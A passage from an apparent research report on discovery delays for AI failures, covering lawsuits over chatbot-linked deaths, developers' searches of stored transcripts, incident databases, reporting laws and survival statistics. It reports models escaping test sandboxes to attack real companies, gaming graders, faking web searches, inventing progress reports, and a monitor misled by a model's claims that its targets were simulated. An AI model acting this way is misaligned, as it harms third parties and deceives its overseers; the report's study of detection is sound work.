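When a user dies, the conversations may exist only on the user's device or account and on the company's servers. A family that can unlock the phone may find them there, as the Raines did, and can publish parts of them in a complaint. The company's copy also includes records users never see, such as risk scores and internal reports. Adams's estate complained that OpenAI had refused to give it Soelberg's full chat history.

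Once a US lawsuit is under way, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath, a process called "discovery". The documents often stay private until one side files them openly or uses them at a trial, and a judge may keep some sealed. A settlement can end the process before the documents become public. Garcia's claims about defective design and inadequate warnings survived a first challenge in May 2025, but the case settled before the court ruled on their merits, according to the legal site Mondaq.

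Defendants can also demand evidence from the families who sue them. OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of their son's memorial services and a list of the people who attended. A defendant may have legitimate reasons to look for other causes of a death, but a grieving family that expects such requests may decide not to sue, which would keep its case out of the public record.

State governments can investigate without waiting for a family to come forward. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida filed a similar one in June. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, citing whistleblowers, the company's own admissions and harm to users. Such suits could bring out records about many users at once, whereas a family's complaint mainly concerns one.

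### Why companies may avoid recording harm

Lawsuits can also discourage companies from creating the records that would reveal a failure early. McGregor (2026) argues this in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, drawing on eight years of work on the AI Incident Database, which he founded. He had hoped companies would contribute their own reports of AI failures, since they have the engineers and the context to explain them, but few have.

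McGregor thinks the main reason is liability. A plaintiff has to establish a harm to win damages, and courts can order a company to hand over an honest internal account of what went wrong and why, which can supply the evidence. He says companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". He says one reason for their caution is a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending.

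He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that does not increase liability. This could make products safer, but outsiders might never learn what had gone wrong, so a fault that was repaired quickly could have no date of public discovery.

It is hard to tell how much the risk of litigation discourages companies from reporting failures, because nobody can count the reports they chose not to write. Litigation and publicity sometimes prompt disclosure instead. Two months after the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published estimates of how many conversations showed signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis, although this gave plaintiffs numbers to cite.

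### What a lawsuit can establish

A complaint is one side's account, written to win a case. Plaintiffs choose which of thousands of messages to quote, and the company may later point to others, as OpenAI did when it cited a hundred referrals to help. The Volokh Conspiracy warns that the plaintiffs' request to coordinate the ChatGPT cases is also partisan. Tech Justice Law says that Habib had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death, but no court has tested those claims yet.

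Even complete logs may not show what caused a death. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. At that rate, 800 million people would have about 72,000 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. This is only a rough guide because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of humanity, but it means that many people who die by suicide will have used a chatbot beforehand. In some cases, the content of the conversations is much stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed than the fact that the person used one, but it is still difficult to know whether the person would have lived without it.

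The date of a failure is easier to establish than its effect. If authentic logs show that a chatbot helped a child plan a suicide, the chatbot failed on that day, whatever else contributed to the death. The long delays in discovering these failures would therefore be the same even if the families lost in court.

Court files and investigations depend on somebody having found the conversation. Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents for their collection of chatbot failures, but included only those where the exact conversation, or a significant part of it, was public. Reputational damage was the main harm to the operator in almost 90% of the cases they kept, which they attribute partly to relying on public reports. Raine's conversations would not have qualified until his parents unlocked his phone and went to court.

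## Searches of stored logs: misbehaviour no user had reported

AI developers keep transcripts of much of what their models do in tests and in public use. A transcript contains the prompts, the model's answers, its actions with tools such as a web browser, and often the reasoning it wrote before answering. People read only a tiny share of these transcripts, so evidence of a failure can go unnoticed for months. In 2026 Anthropic searched its files and found four incidents in which its models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. The oldest happened at least six months before the company found it.

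Evaluators already had reason to read transcripts, because a test score doesn't show how the model got it. NIST, the US standards agency, has collected examples of models that cheated. METR, which evaluates AI models, saw some of them change the code that graded their work. Scale AI, another evaluator, found models looking up answers online. When it blocked the website that hosted many of the tests, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

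### Anthropic's search of its test records

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computers, so they know what safeguards it needs. The target is normally a fictional company on a closed network. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from such a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

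An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In six runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude attacked real organisations. Reporters cannot calculate a rate like this because they don't know how many conversations went well.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

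In one incident, Claude uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public software registry. The registry's security systems removed it within about an hour, after 15 computer systems had installed it. But nobody seems to have traced the package to an AI model until Anthropic searched its transcripts.

The July search also missed a case. Anthropic had used AI agents to pick out the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while assembling records for METR's independent investigation, it found transcripts that the agents had overlooked. One recorded a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had taken six to eight months to find it, and the public learned of it in September.

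Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

All four incidents happened in tests before release, and the models ran without the usual safeguards. The discovery delays given here are therefore measured from the test, not from launch as they are for chatbots. The models did reach the public, and people were using Opus 4.6 by early March, when no one had yet read the transcript of the January attack. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and says the safeguards in its public products would have blocked it. But the company runs these tests to learn about a model before launch, and it admits that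 its checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

Anthropic took about six more weeks to work out what the transcripts meant. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. By September it thought that Claude had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. It had shown the results of each action, in isolation, to separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the package. The copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of cases.

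### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of the incident to 12 May, when an AI agent in a training run left a message for other agents on an internal server. In late May, an internal team noticed similar messages and instances of forbidden internet access. But the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant these signs were.

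The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and eventually ran code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July started an investigation that linked the intrusion to OpenAI's models the next day. The public learned of the intrusion after five days and of its cause after ten, but 70 days had passed since the first sign.

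As OpenAI continued its review, it found a few cases in which its models had used other people's accounts on other services. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. OpenAI had already used the incident to improve that monitoring, so the claim probably overstates how well an earlier version would have done.

A Meta model attacked another company's systems during a test by Irregular. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), but Fortune (2026) reports that The Information broke the story on 6 August and that Meta then confirmed it. Irregular called the cause the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The reports do not give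 the date of the test, so the delay is unknown.

On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular (statement in Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). Until then, Google had been one of the few leading developers with no known lapse of this kind (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google said that Gemini had stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that the company did not regard the behaviour as misalignment.

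In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the case. Anthropic was referring to it publicly by early September, within about ten weeks of the incident.

| Tester and target | When it happened | When the tester found it | When it became public | Time until public |
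|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | September | 7 to 8 months |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Google, three companies | May 2026 | By September | 18 September | 110 to 140 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 16 July; cause on 21 July | 5 days; cause after 10 |
| UK AI Security Institute, software project | July 2026 | By early September | By early September | Up to 10 weeks |
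| Meta, unnamed company | Not reported | By early August | 5 or 6 August | Unknown |

The dated incidents happened over at least five months, but all of the cases became public within about nine weeks. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, which exposed a fault in Irregular's tests that had also affected other developers. The dates of discovery therefore depend heavily on when people started looking. Anthropic needed only a day to find incidents that had been in its records for up to three or four months, and they might have gone unnoticed much longer if OpenAI had said nothing.

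### GPT-5.1's imaginary searches

Searches of everyday conversations can reveal less dramatic failures. After its launch in November 2025, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Users would have had trouble spotting it, because the arithmetic could be correct and they might have had no reason to check whether the model had searched. The developer's log, however, records what the tool did.

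The study's categories of misalignment slightly refine those in a post OpenAI published in December 2025. If that post already included calculator hacking, the public could have learned of it within seven weeks of GPT-5.1's launch. The behaviour continued after it was found, at measured rates of 11 per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and 35 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

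The same researchers tested whether stored conversations could reveal a model's faults before its launch. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next answer. A grading model checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or claiming to be working in the background. After the launch, they applied the same grader to real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those from the test. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models from August 2025 to March 2026.

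Models can usually recognise an ordinary test and may behave better when they do, but replayed real conversations are harder to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

The method was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 12 times. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got it right 7 times. When the researchers included smaller changes, the scores were closer, with the method right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

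Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so assuming that each rate would stay the same would probably also produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the replay method was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories but no more accurate overall. Where rates had changed substantially, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories.

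The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. Replaying old conversations suggested a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the rate had not changed from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. The researchers mostly blame differences between the software they used for the replay and the software that runs ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed the suspected problem. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

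The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use, but these were not strictly forecasts, because they revised their method after the model's launch.

The researchers also used an automated audit to look for new misbehaviours. They say it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's launch. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because they already knew about the fault when they ran the check, and it is a single, fairly common example. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour.

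The sample size limits what that negative result can rule out. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. A misbehaviour in 2.86 of every 100,000 answers would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If their assumption is right, the audit should therefore have found any new misbehaviour at least that common. But ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Even if each received only one answer a week, a misbehaviour with a rate just under 2.86 per 100,000 would affect almost 23,000 answers a week.

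A replay of one million conversations would usually miss much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The replay would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

### AI reviewers

OpenAI has also used language models to look for faults without specifying which ones. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes model reviewers that searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, then checked whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain it. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models.

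In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight answers in a row by asking whether the user wanted the next step instead of taking it, though each question alone would have seemed at most a minor fault.

Sheahan says that some of the problems were apparently imperceptible to users. The published examples are weak evidence for this, because in most of them the user complained or was visibly annoyed. They are better evidence that the reviewers can find complaints that people made only to the chatbot, which would never appear on a forum or in a newspaper. Sheahan does not give dates for the faults, so readers cannot tell how long they had lasted.

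Newer models were better reviewers when measured against human experts' judgements. GPT-5 detected problems more accurately than o3, which did better than o1, and GPT-5's severity ratings were also closer to the experts'. A company that keeps its transcripts could therefore search them again with a better model and find failures it had missed, some perhaps long after it had withdrawn the model that caused them.

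### What searches miss

A search finds the kind of failure its designers had in mind. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts began by looking for signs of internet access, so it provides little evidence about misbehaviour that didn't involve the internet. Finding the four known incidents again was a useful check, but the company already knew what they looked like when it designed the search. A harder test would be whether the search could find misbehaviour that someone else had planted.

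Searching logs for unhappy users could easily miss ChatGPT's flattery of April 2025, which many users liked, or a delusion that a user was happy for ChatGPT to encourage. A reviewer who judged one conversation at a time would also have little reason to report a single mention of goblins by ChatGPT.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the transcript of the PyPI incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude's actions. Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, itself a language model, treated this as true. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Removing the reasoning does not always help, though. In another of the incidents, the monitor raised an alarm only because Claude had identified the harm in its written reasoning.

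Log searches leave out some conversations. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. These exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, but the study would have missed, for example, a fault that mainly affected uploaded documents.

Outsiders cannot normally search a developer's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use the replay method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat gives outsiders a rough way to check ordinary chatbots,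 but it contains little that resembles the long autonomous tasks during which models broke into real companies in 2026.

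## Incident databases: what aggregate records show about delay

Several organisations keep public databases of harm involving AI. These databases record when a harm happened and when someone reported it, but not when the faulty version launched. Researchers have used them to calculate reporting delays, including a median of one day for deepfakes and a mean of 170 days for self-driving cars. Neither figure measures how long a language model's faults stay hidden after launch.

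### How three databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). A research assistant found most of its first cases by searching Google and reading promising results from the top three pages. The database therefore describes its contents as representative of "public incidents", not of everything known in the industry. People now submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group them into incidents.

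According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the database's editors accept only specific events in which an AI system helped cause harm or nearly did. A chatbot's wrong answer normally doesn't qualify if nobody relied on it, nor does a security weakness that nobody exploited. ChatGPT's goblins would probably be excluded, although they were a real fault with a measurable delay before discovery. Atherton and McGregor also warn that the database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and may miss harms inside private organisations.

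The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents that so far relies entirely on news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same happening into an event, and language models classify the event as actual harm, potential harm or neither. The software runs every day on events one to four days old. An article published later is likely to enter the monitor as a separate event, so a lawsuit over a death the year before could look like a new incident. This makes the monitor particularly unsuitable for measuring long delays.

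MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. It also separates harm before deployment from harm after it. The Initiative finds that the overwhelming majority comes after deployment, but this does not show how long after. Because the tracker and the database contain the same cases, a pattern that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

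### Reporting delay and discovery delay

The AI Incident Database has a page on "reporting lag", the gap between an incident's date and the publication of the first report about it. Its submission form asks for both dates but not the launch date, so the lag leaves out the time between launch and the first known harm.

In Adam Raine's case, an editor who dated the incident to his death would record a delay of four and a half months, but the delay measured from the launch of GPT-4o is fifteen months.

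The recorded incident date is sometimes a substitute for the date of the harm. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event or, for a continuing harm, the date it first occurred. If editors cannot establish that date, they may use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of their main source. When they use the date of the first report, the recorded reporting delay is always zero. For example, nobody knows when New York City's chatbot first misled a business owner. An editor who used the date of The Markup's article would record no delay, although the chatbot had been online for over five months.

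Even the start of a well-documented harm can be unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The exact date when the faulty components entered the decision process is unknown. The editors also had to choose between recording one long incident and recording a separate one for each family, which would change any average delay.

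### Self-driving cars and deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues studied 565 reports on 75 incidents with self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025. They subtracted the incident date from the report date and found a mean delay of 170 days.

A few very long delays probably account for much of that mean. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days, but it is a rough guide. It implies that 5% of delays exceed three years, whereas they found that 5% exceeded about six months. There were also between seven and eight reports for every incident, and if the mean includes follow-up articles, it will be longer than the average time to the first report. However, the calculation excluded delays of more than five years, which lowers the mean.

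Reports of self-driving car collisions also give researchers a rare way to check what the news misses. Companies that test these cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the incidents in the AI Incident Database, month by month from January 2019. The state recorded up to 22 collisions in a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. Shifting the database's figures by two months, to allow for late news coverage, raised the correlation to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

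The researchers then used each record to classify every month by how serious the problem seemed, for example as rapidly expanding or persistent but under control. The classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell to almost none, but the publicity increased the number of incidents in the database.

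Part of the mismatch arises because the database includes incidents outside California and cars with driver-assistance features, while the state's testing programme covers neither. The study also reports 85 months of overlap, although the dates it gives span only 74. Still, a correlation this weak suggests that news reports are a poor guide to how often collisions happen. Abraham and colleagues adjust recent months for reports still to come, but this cannot account for collisions that reporters never cover.

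In an analysis of 296 deepfake incidents, the median reporting delay since 2021 was one day. This can't be compared directly with the 170-day mean, because a median is hardly affected by a few long delays. A short delay is also to be expected, because deepfakes often do their harm by circulating in public, where reporters can see them, and because the editors may date a deepfake by its first report if its first appearance is unknown.

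Neither result transfers easily to chatbots, whose mistakes are often much less obvious than a collision.

### Bajaj's count of silent failures

In August 2026, Bajaj estimated how long each of 50 failures took to find. Of these cases, 36 came from public sources such as court documents, regulators' filings and company post-mortems. Bajaj invented the other 14 by combining features of anonymised business failures. Of the 36 public cases, 19 (53%) were silent failures.

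| Kind of failure | Public cases | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as servers running out of memory | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Integration, such as outdated documents fed to the model | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Model drift, such as an unannounced update | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
| Evaluation, meaning faults in the tests or monitoring themselves | 5 | 5 | 30 days |

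The 53% share of silent failures is weak evidence about failures in general. Evaluation failures are silent by definition, and without them the share falls to 45% (14 of 31). The 14 invented cases cannot confirm the result, although Bajaj argues that it is robust because including them gives 52%. Even if the 36 real cases were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 68%.

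The public cases are far from a random sample. Bajaj acknowledges that failures which reach courts and regulators are severe by nature, and 81% of the public cases are rated high or critical. A fault that engineers fix within an hour rarely leads to a court case, so this selection probably inflates the share of silent failures. Silent failures that nobody has found are missing too, which lowers that share. Some of the cases have little to do with language models. One source is the inquiry into Horizon, accounting software that the British Post Office began using in 1999.

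One person assigned all the labels. A second engineer checked 20 cases and agreed on the kind of failure every time, but did not check whether the failures were silent.

The detection times also contradict the labels. More than half of the public cases are labeled silent, which implies that they took weeks to months to surface. The median detection time for all public cases would then have to be at least weeks, but Bajaj gives it as 72 hours. The bibliography also contains errors, including an entry that combines the identifier of *When Errors Become Narratives* with a different title and different authors.

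The most believable result is that infrastructure failures are found fastest, because a server that stops responding triggers an ordinary alarm. However, this result is based on only four public cases.

### One system and its owner

*When Errors Become Narratives* avoids some of these problems by closely following one system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a single computer, such as summarising news and sending its owner a daily digest. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, the owner and Claude, which helped to build and run the system, investigated 22 failures that had continued for some time while every automatic check passed.

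These failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the shortest case, the assistant wrote notes into a file that happened to control its replies, and every answer reached the owner blank. In the longest, the operating system blocked both the backups to an external drive and the tools used to investigate, which returned empty results that looked normal. In another case, an error message got into the material for a digest, and the language model turned it into a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis".

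A person caught roughly 70% of the failures through ordinary use, for example when the owner noticed that a digest seemed shallow or had not arrived. The system's 4,286 automatic tests found almost none, largely because the study covered only silent failures, which excluded any fault that the tests caught at once. The 70% is a rough estimate, since the owner and Claude classified the failures without an independent check and, according to the study, the owner may be unusually attentive.

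A follow-up paper, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), describes an automatic reader built for the same system. It combined fixed rules drawn from past failures with a language model that had to quote evidence for any failure it reported. Of the 24 failures in the enlarged collection, 16 had left nothing in the output for such a reader to find. If people discovered about 70% of the original 22, they must have found some by noticing what was missing or by knowing what the system was supposed to do.

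The reader's fixed rules caught all six examples of known failures and raised no false alarms on four sound outputs, but missed all four examples of new kinds of failure. The reader raised no alarms in 12 days of live operation, so its accuracy in real use is unknown. Wu also recorded ten silent failures in the reader itself. It once reported that a document had been cut short when the reader had processed only the first part.

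These two studies show that a person can find faults that thousands of tests miss. They cannot show how often this happens elsewhere, and *When Errors Become Narratives* does not claim that its percentages apply to other systems. The assistant's owner in that study had built it, knew what each job should produce and received the results every day. Someone asking a chatbot an unfamiliar question has no such knowledge to check the answer against. A popular chatbot has many more readers, but each sees only a few of its answers.

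### What the law requires developers to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gaps in databases built from news coverage. Abraham and colleagues recommend that governments require reports of all AI incidents, within 24 hours for the most severe and 15 days for the mildest. Existing laws have similar deadlines but cover far fewer cases.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duty to report serious incidents with general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The Act requires those reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines.

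California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. Both concern developers of the most advanced models.

| Rules | Start date | Deadline for reporting | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harm or disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware of the incident |
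| EU, most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Under the code, the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident |

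All of these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they limit how long a company may withhold a known problem from the authorities, but not how long a fault may go unnoticed. For example, if one of them had covered the January 2026 attack that Anthropic found only in August, the deadline would have run from August. California's rule for self-driving cars is stricter in this respect because its ten days run from the collision, but a company normally knows when its car has crashed.

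Reporting a failure to an authority does not make it public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The legal definitions of a reportable incident also exclude most of the failures that made the news. California's definition covers events such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. None of these laws would normally require developers to report an update that causes a model to flatter users or makes a programming assistant forgetful.

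## Estimating delay when undiscovered failures are missing from the data

News archives, post-mortems, court files and incident databases include a failure only after somebody has found it. Average delays calculated from them therefore tend to be too short, and collecting more cases of the same kind does not help. Researchers who study epidemics have long faced this problem and have several remedies, but each needs either an assumption about the missing cases or a different way of collecting data.

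### Censoring and truncation

Suppose four chatbot updates launch on the same day, each with one fault. The public discovers three, after 2, 10 and 60 days. By day 100, nobody has found the fourth.

A researcher who picked the four updates on launch day and followed them knows that the fourth delay is longer than 100 days. This case is called right-censored because the researcher is following it but the event has not happened by the time the data end. The researcher can still use the incomplete case to conclude that the average of the four delays is more than 43 days.

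A second researcher starts on day 100 by searching for reported failures, finds three, and calculates an average delay of 24 days. This sample is right-truncated, meaning a case enters the data only if the event, here discovery, has already happened. The list has no entry for the fourth failure, not even one marked "pending", so the researcher can't tell from it whether one failure is missing or a thousand.

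The first researcher could make the same mistake by deleting the fourth case as incomplete. In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) warn that leaving out censored cases amounts to truncating the data. Truncation is sometimes hard to avoid. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* gives the example of people who caught HIV from contaminated blood. Researchers could identify only those who had developed AIDS before the study ended, so short incubation periods were overrepresented.

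### A hundred failures after one year

A larger invented example shows how far off an estimate from a truncated list can be. In it, 100 failures launch on the same day. Half are easy to find, with a mean discovery delay of 2 days, and half are hard to find, with a mean of 500 days. Within each half the delays are exponential, so an undiscovered failure has the same chance of being discovered each day, no matter how long it has existed. The share still undiscovered after t days is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean delay in days for that half.

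After a year, the public has found practically all of the 50 easy failures. Of the hard ones, a share of e^(−365/500) = 0.482 is still undiscovered, or 24.1 failures, and the public knows of the other 25.9. The list therefore contains about 76 failures. (These are expected numbers, so they need not be whole.)

Adding up e^(−t/500) over the 365 days gives the average time a hard failure spends undiscovered during the year, 500 × (1 − 0.482) = 259 days, or 12,952 days for all 50. The 24.1 that nobody has found make up 8,795 of those days, at 365 days each. The 25.9 known ones make up the other 4,157 days, an average delay of 160 days. The easy failures add 50 × 2 = 100 days, so the mean delay for the whole list is (4,157 + 100) ÷ 75.9, or about 56 days.

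The median delay on the list is the time the public took to find half of the 75.9 known failures. By day 2.8 the public had found 38 of them, 37.7 easy and 0.3 hard, so the median is about 3 days.

The true mean is (2 + 500) ÷ 2 = 251 days, and the list understates it by more than three quarters. The true median is about 8 days, because by day 8.2 the public has found 49.2 easy failures and 0.8 hard ones, or 50 of the original hundred.

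| Observation period | Failures on the list | Mean delay on the list | Median delay on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 53 | 2.7 days | 1.5 days |
| 90 days | 58 | 7.9 days | 1.7 days |
| 1 year | 76 | 56 days | 2.8 days |
| 2 years | 88 | 122 days | 4.2 days |
| 5 years | 99 | 224 days | 7.2 days |
| No limit | 100 | 251 days | 8.2 days |

The list of known failures is most misleading early on. Between day 20 and day 30 the public finds only about one more failure, so a researcher might reasonably conclude that the public has found nearly all of them, even though 47 remain undiscovered.

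Even the true median is a poor summary of these delays, because it falls at the boundary between the failures that were easy to discover and the rest. If 40 of the hundred failures had been easy to discover instead of 50, the median would have been 91 days.

### Following launches from release

A researcher can turn this into a censoring problem by listing launches instead of failures and following each launch from its release. Launches with no reported failure then stay in the data, along with how long each has gone without one.

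The standard method for such data is the Kaplan-Meier estimator. Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, illustrate it with items on test. Of 100 items started in 1955, 30 survive their first year and 15 survive their second. Of 1,000 items started in 1956, 250 survive their first year, but their second has not happened yet. Across both groups, 280 of 1,100 items survive a first year, or 25.5%, and 15 of the 30 items followed for a second year survive it, or 50%. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated 12.7% chance of surviving both years. Leaving out the 250 newer survivors would give 15 in 850, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd.

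At each event, the full method divides the number of cases still without the event by the number under observation just before it. It then multiplies these fractions together. Launches of different ages can all contribute data, each for as long as the researcher has followed it.

If a researcher followed all hundred failures in the invented example for a year, the estimate would give the correct median of about 8 days and show 24% still undiscovered, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. It would not give the mean of 251 days, because that depends on discoveries that have yet to happen. Kaplan and Meier mention a substitute, the mean up to a chosen limit, which a researcher should report along with the share of cases that exceed the limit. With a limit of one year, every longer delay counts as 365 days, and the mean is about 131 days.

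The method assumes that the reason a case is lost is unrelated to when its event would have happened. Kaplan and Meier write that "in practice this assumption deserves careful scrutiny". Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, give the example of patients who leave a drug trial because they are getting sicker. Similarly, a language-model developer might privately find a fault and quietly withdraw the model. Treating that launch as an ordinary loss would make faults look harder to find than they are. Clark and colleagues add that the method assumes cases have the same prospects whether they enter the study early or late. This is doubtful if developers' monitoring improves during the study.

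Some real launches have no fault of the kind being studied, which further complicates the estimate. If 30% of launches have a publicly known privacy leak after two years, the other 70% may have no leaks or may have leaks that nobody has found. The design can estimate only the chance that a launch leads to a public discovery within a given time. To estimate how long faults take to be discovered, a researcher also needs to know which launches had a fault.

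### Correcting a list of known failures

Often a truncated list is all there is. The usual correction is a conditional likelihood. A likelihood is the probability that a proposed distribution of delays gives to the delays actually observed, and the researcher looks for the distribution that makes it highest. The correction takes into account that each case could enter the list only if its discovery came before the cut-off. A failure with a delay of t days, launched c days before the cut-off, contributes

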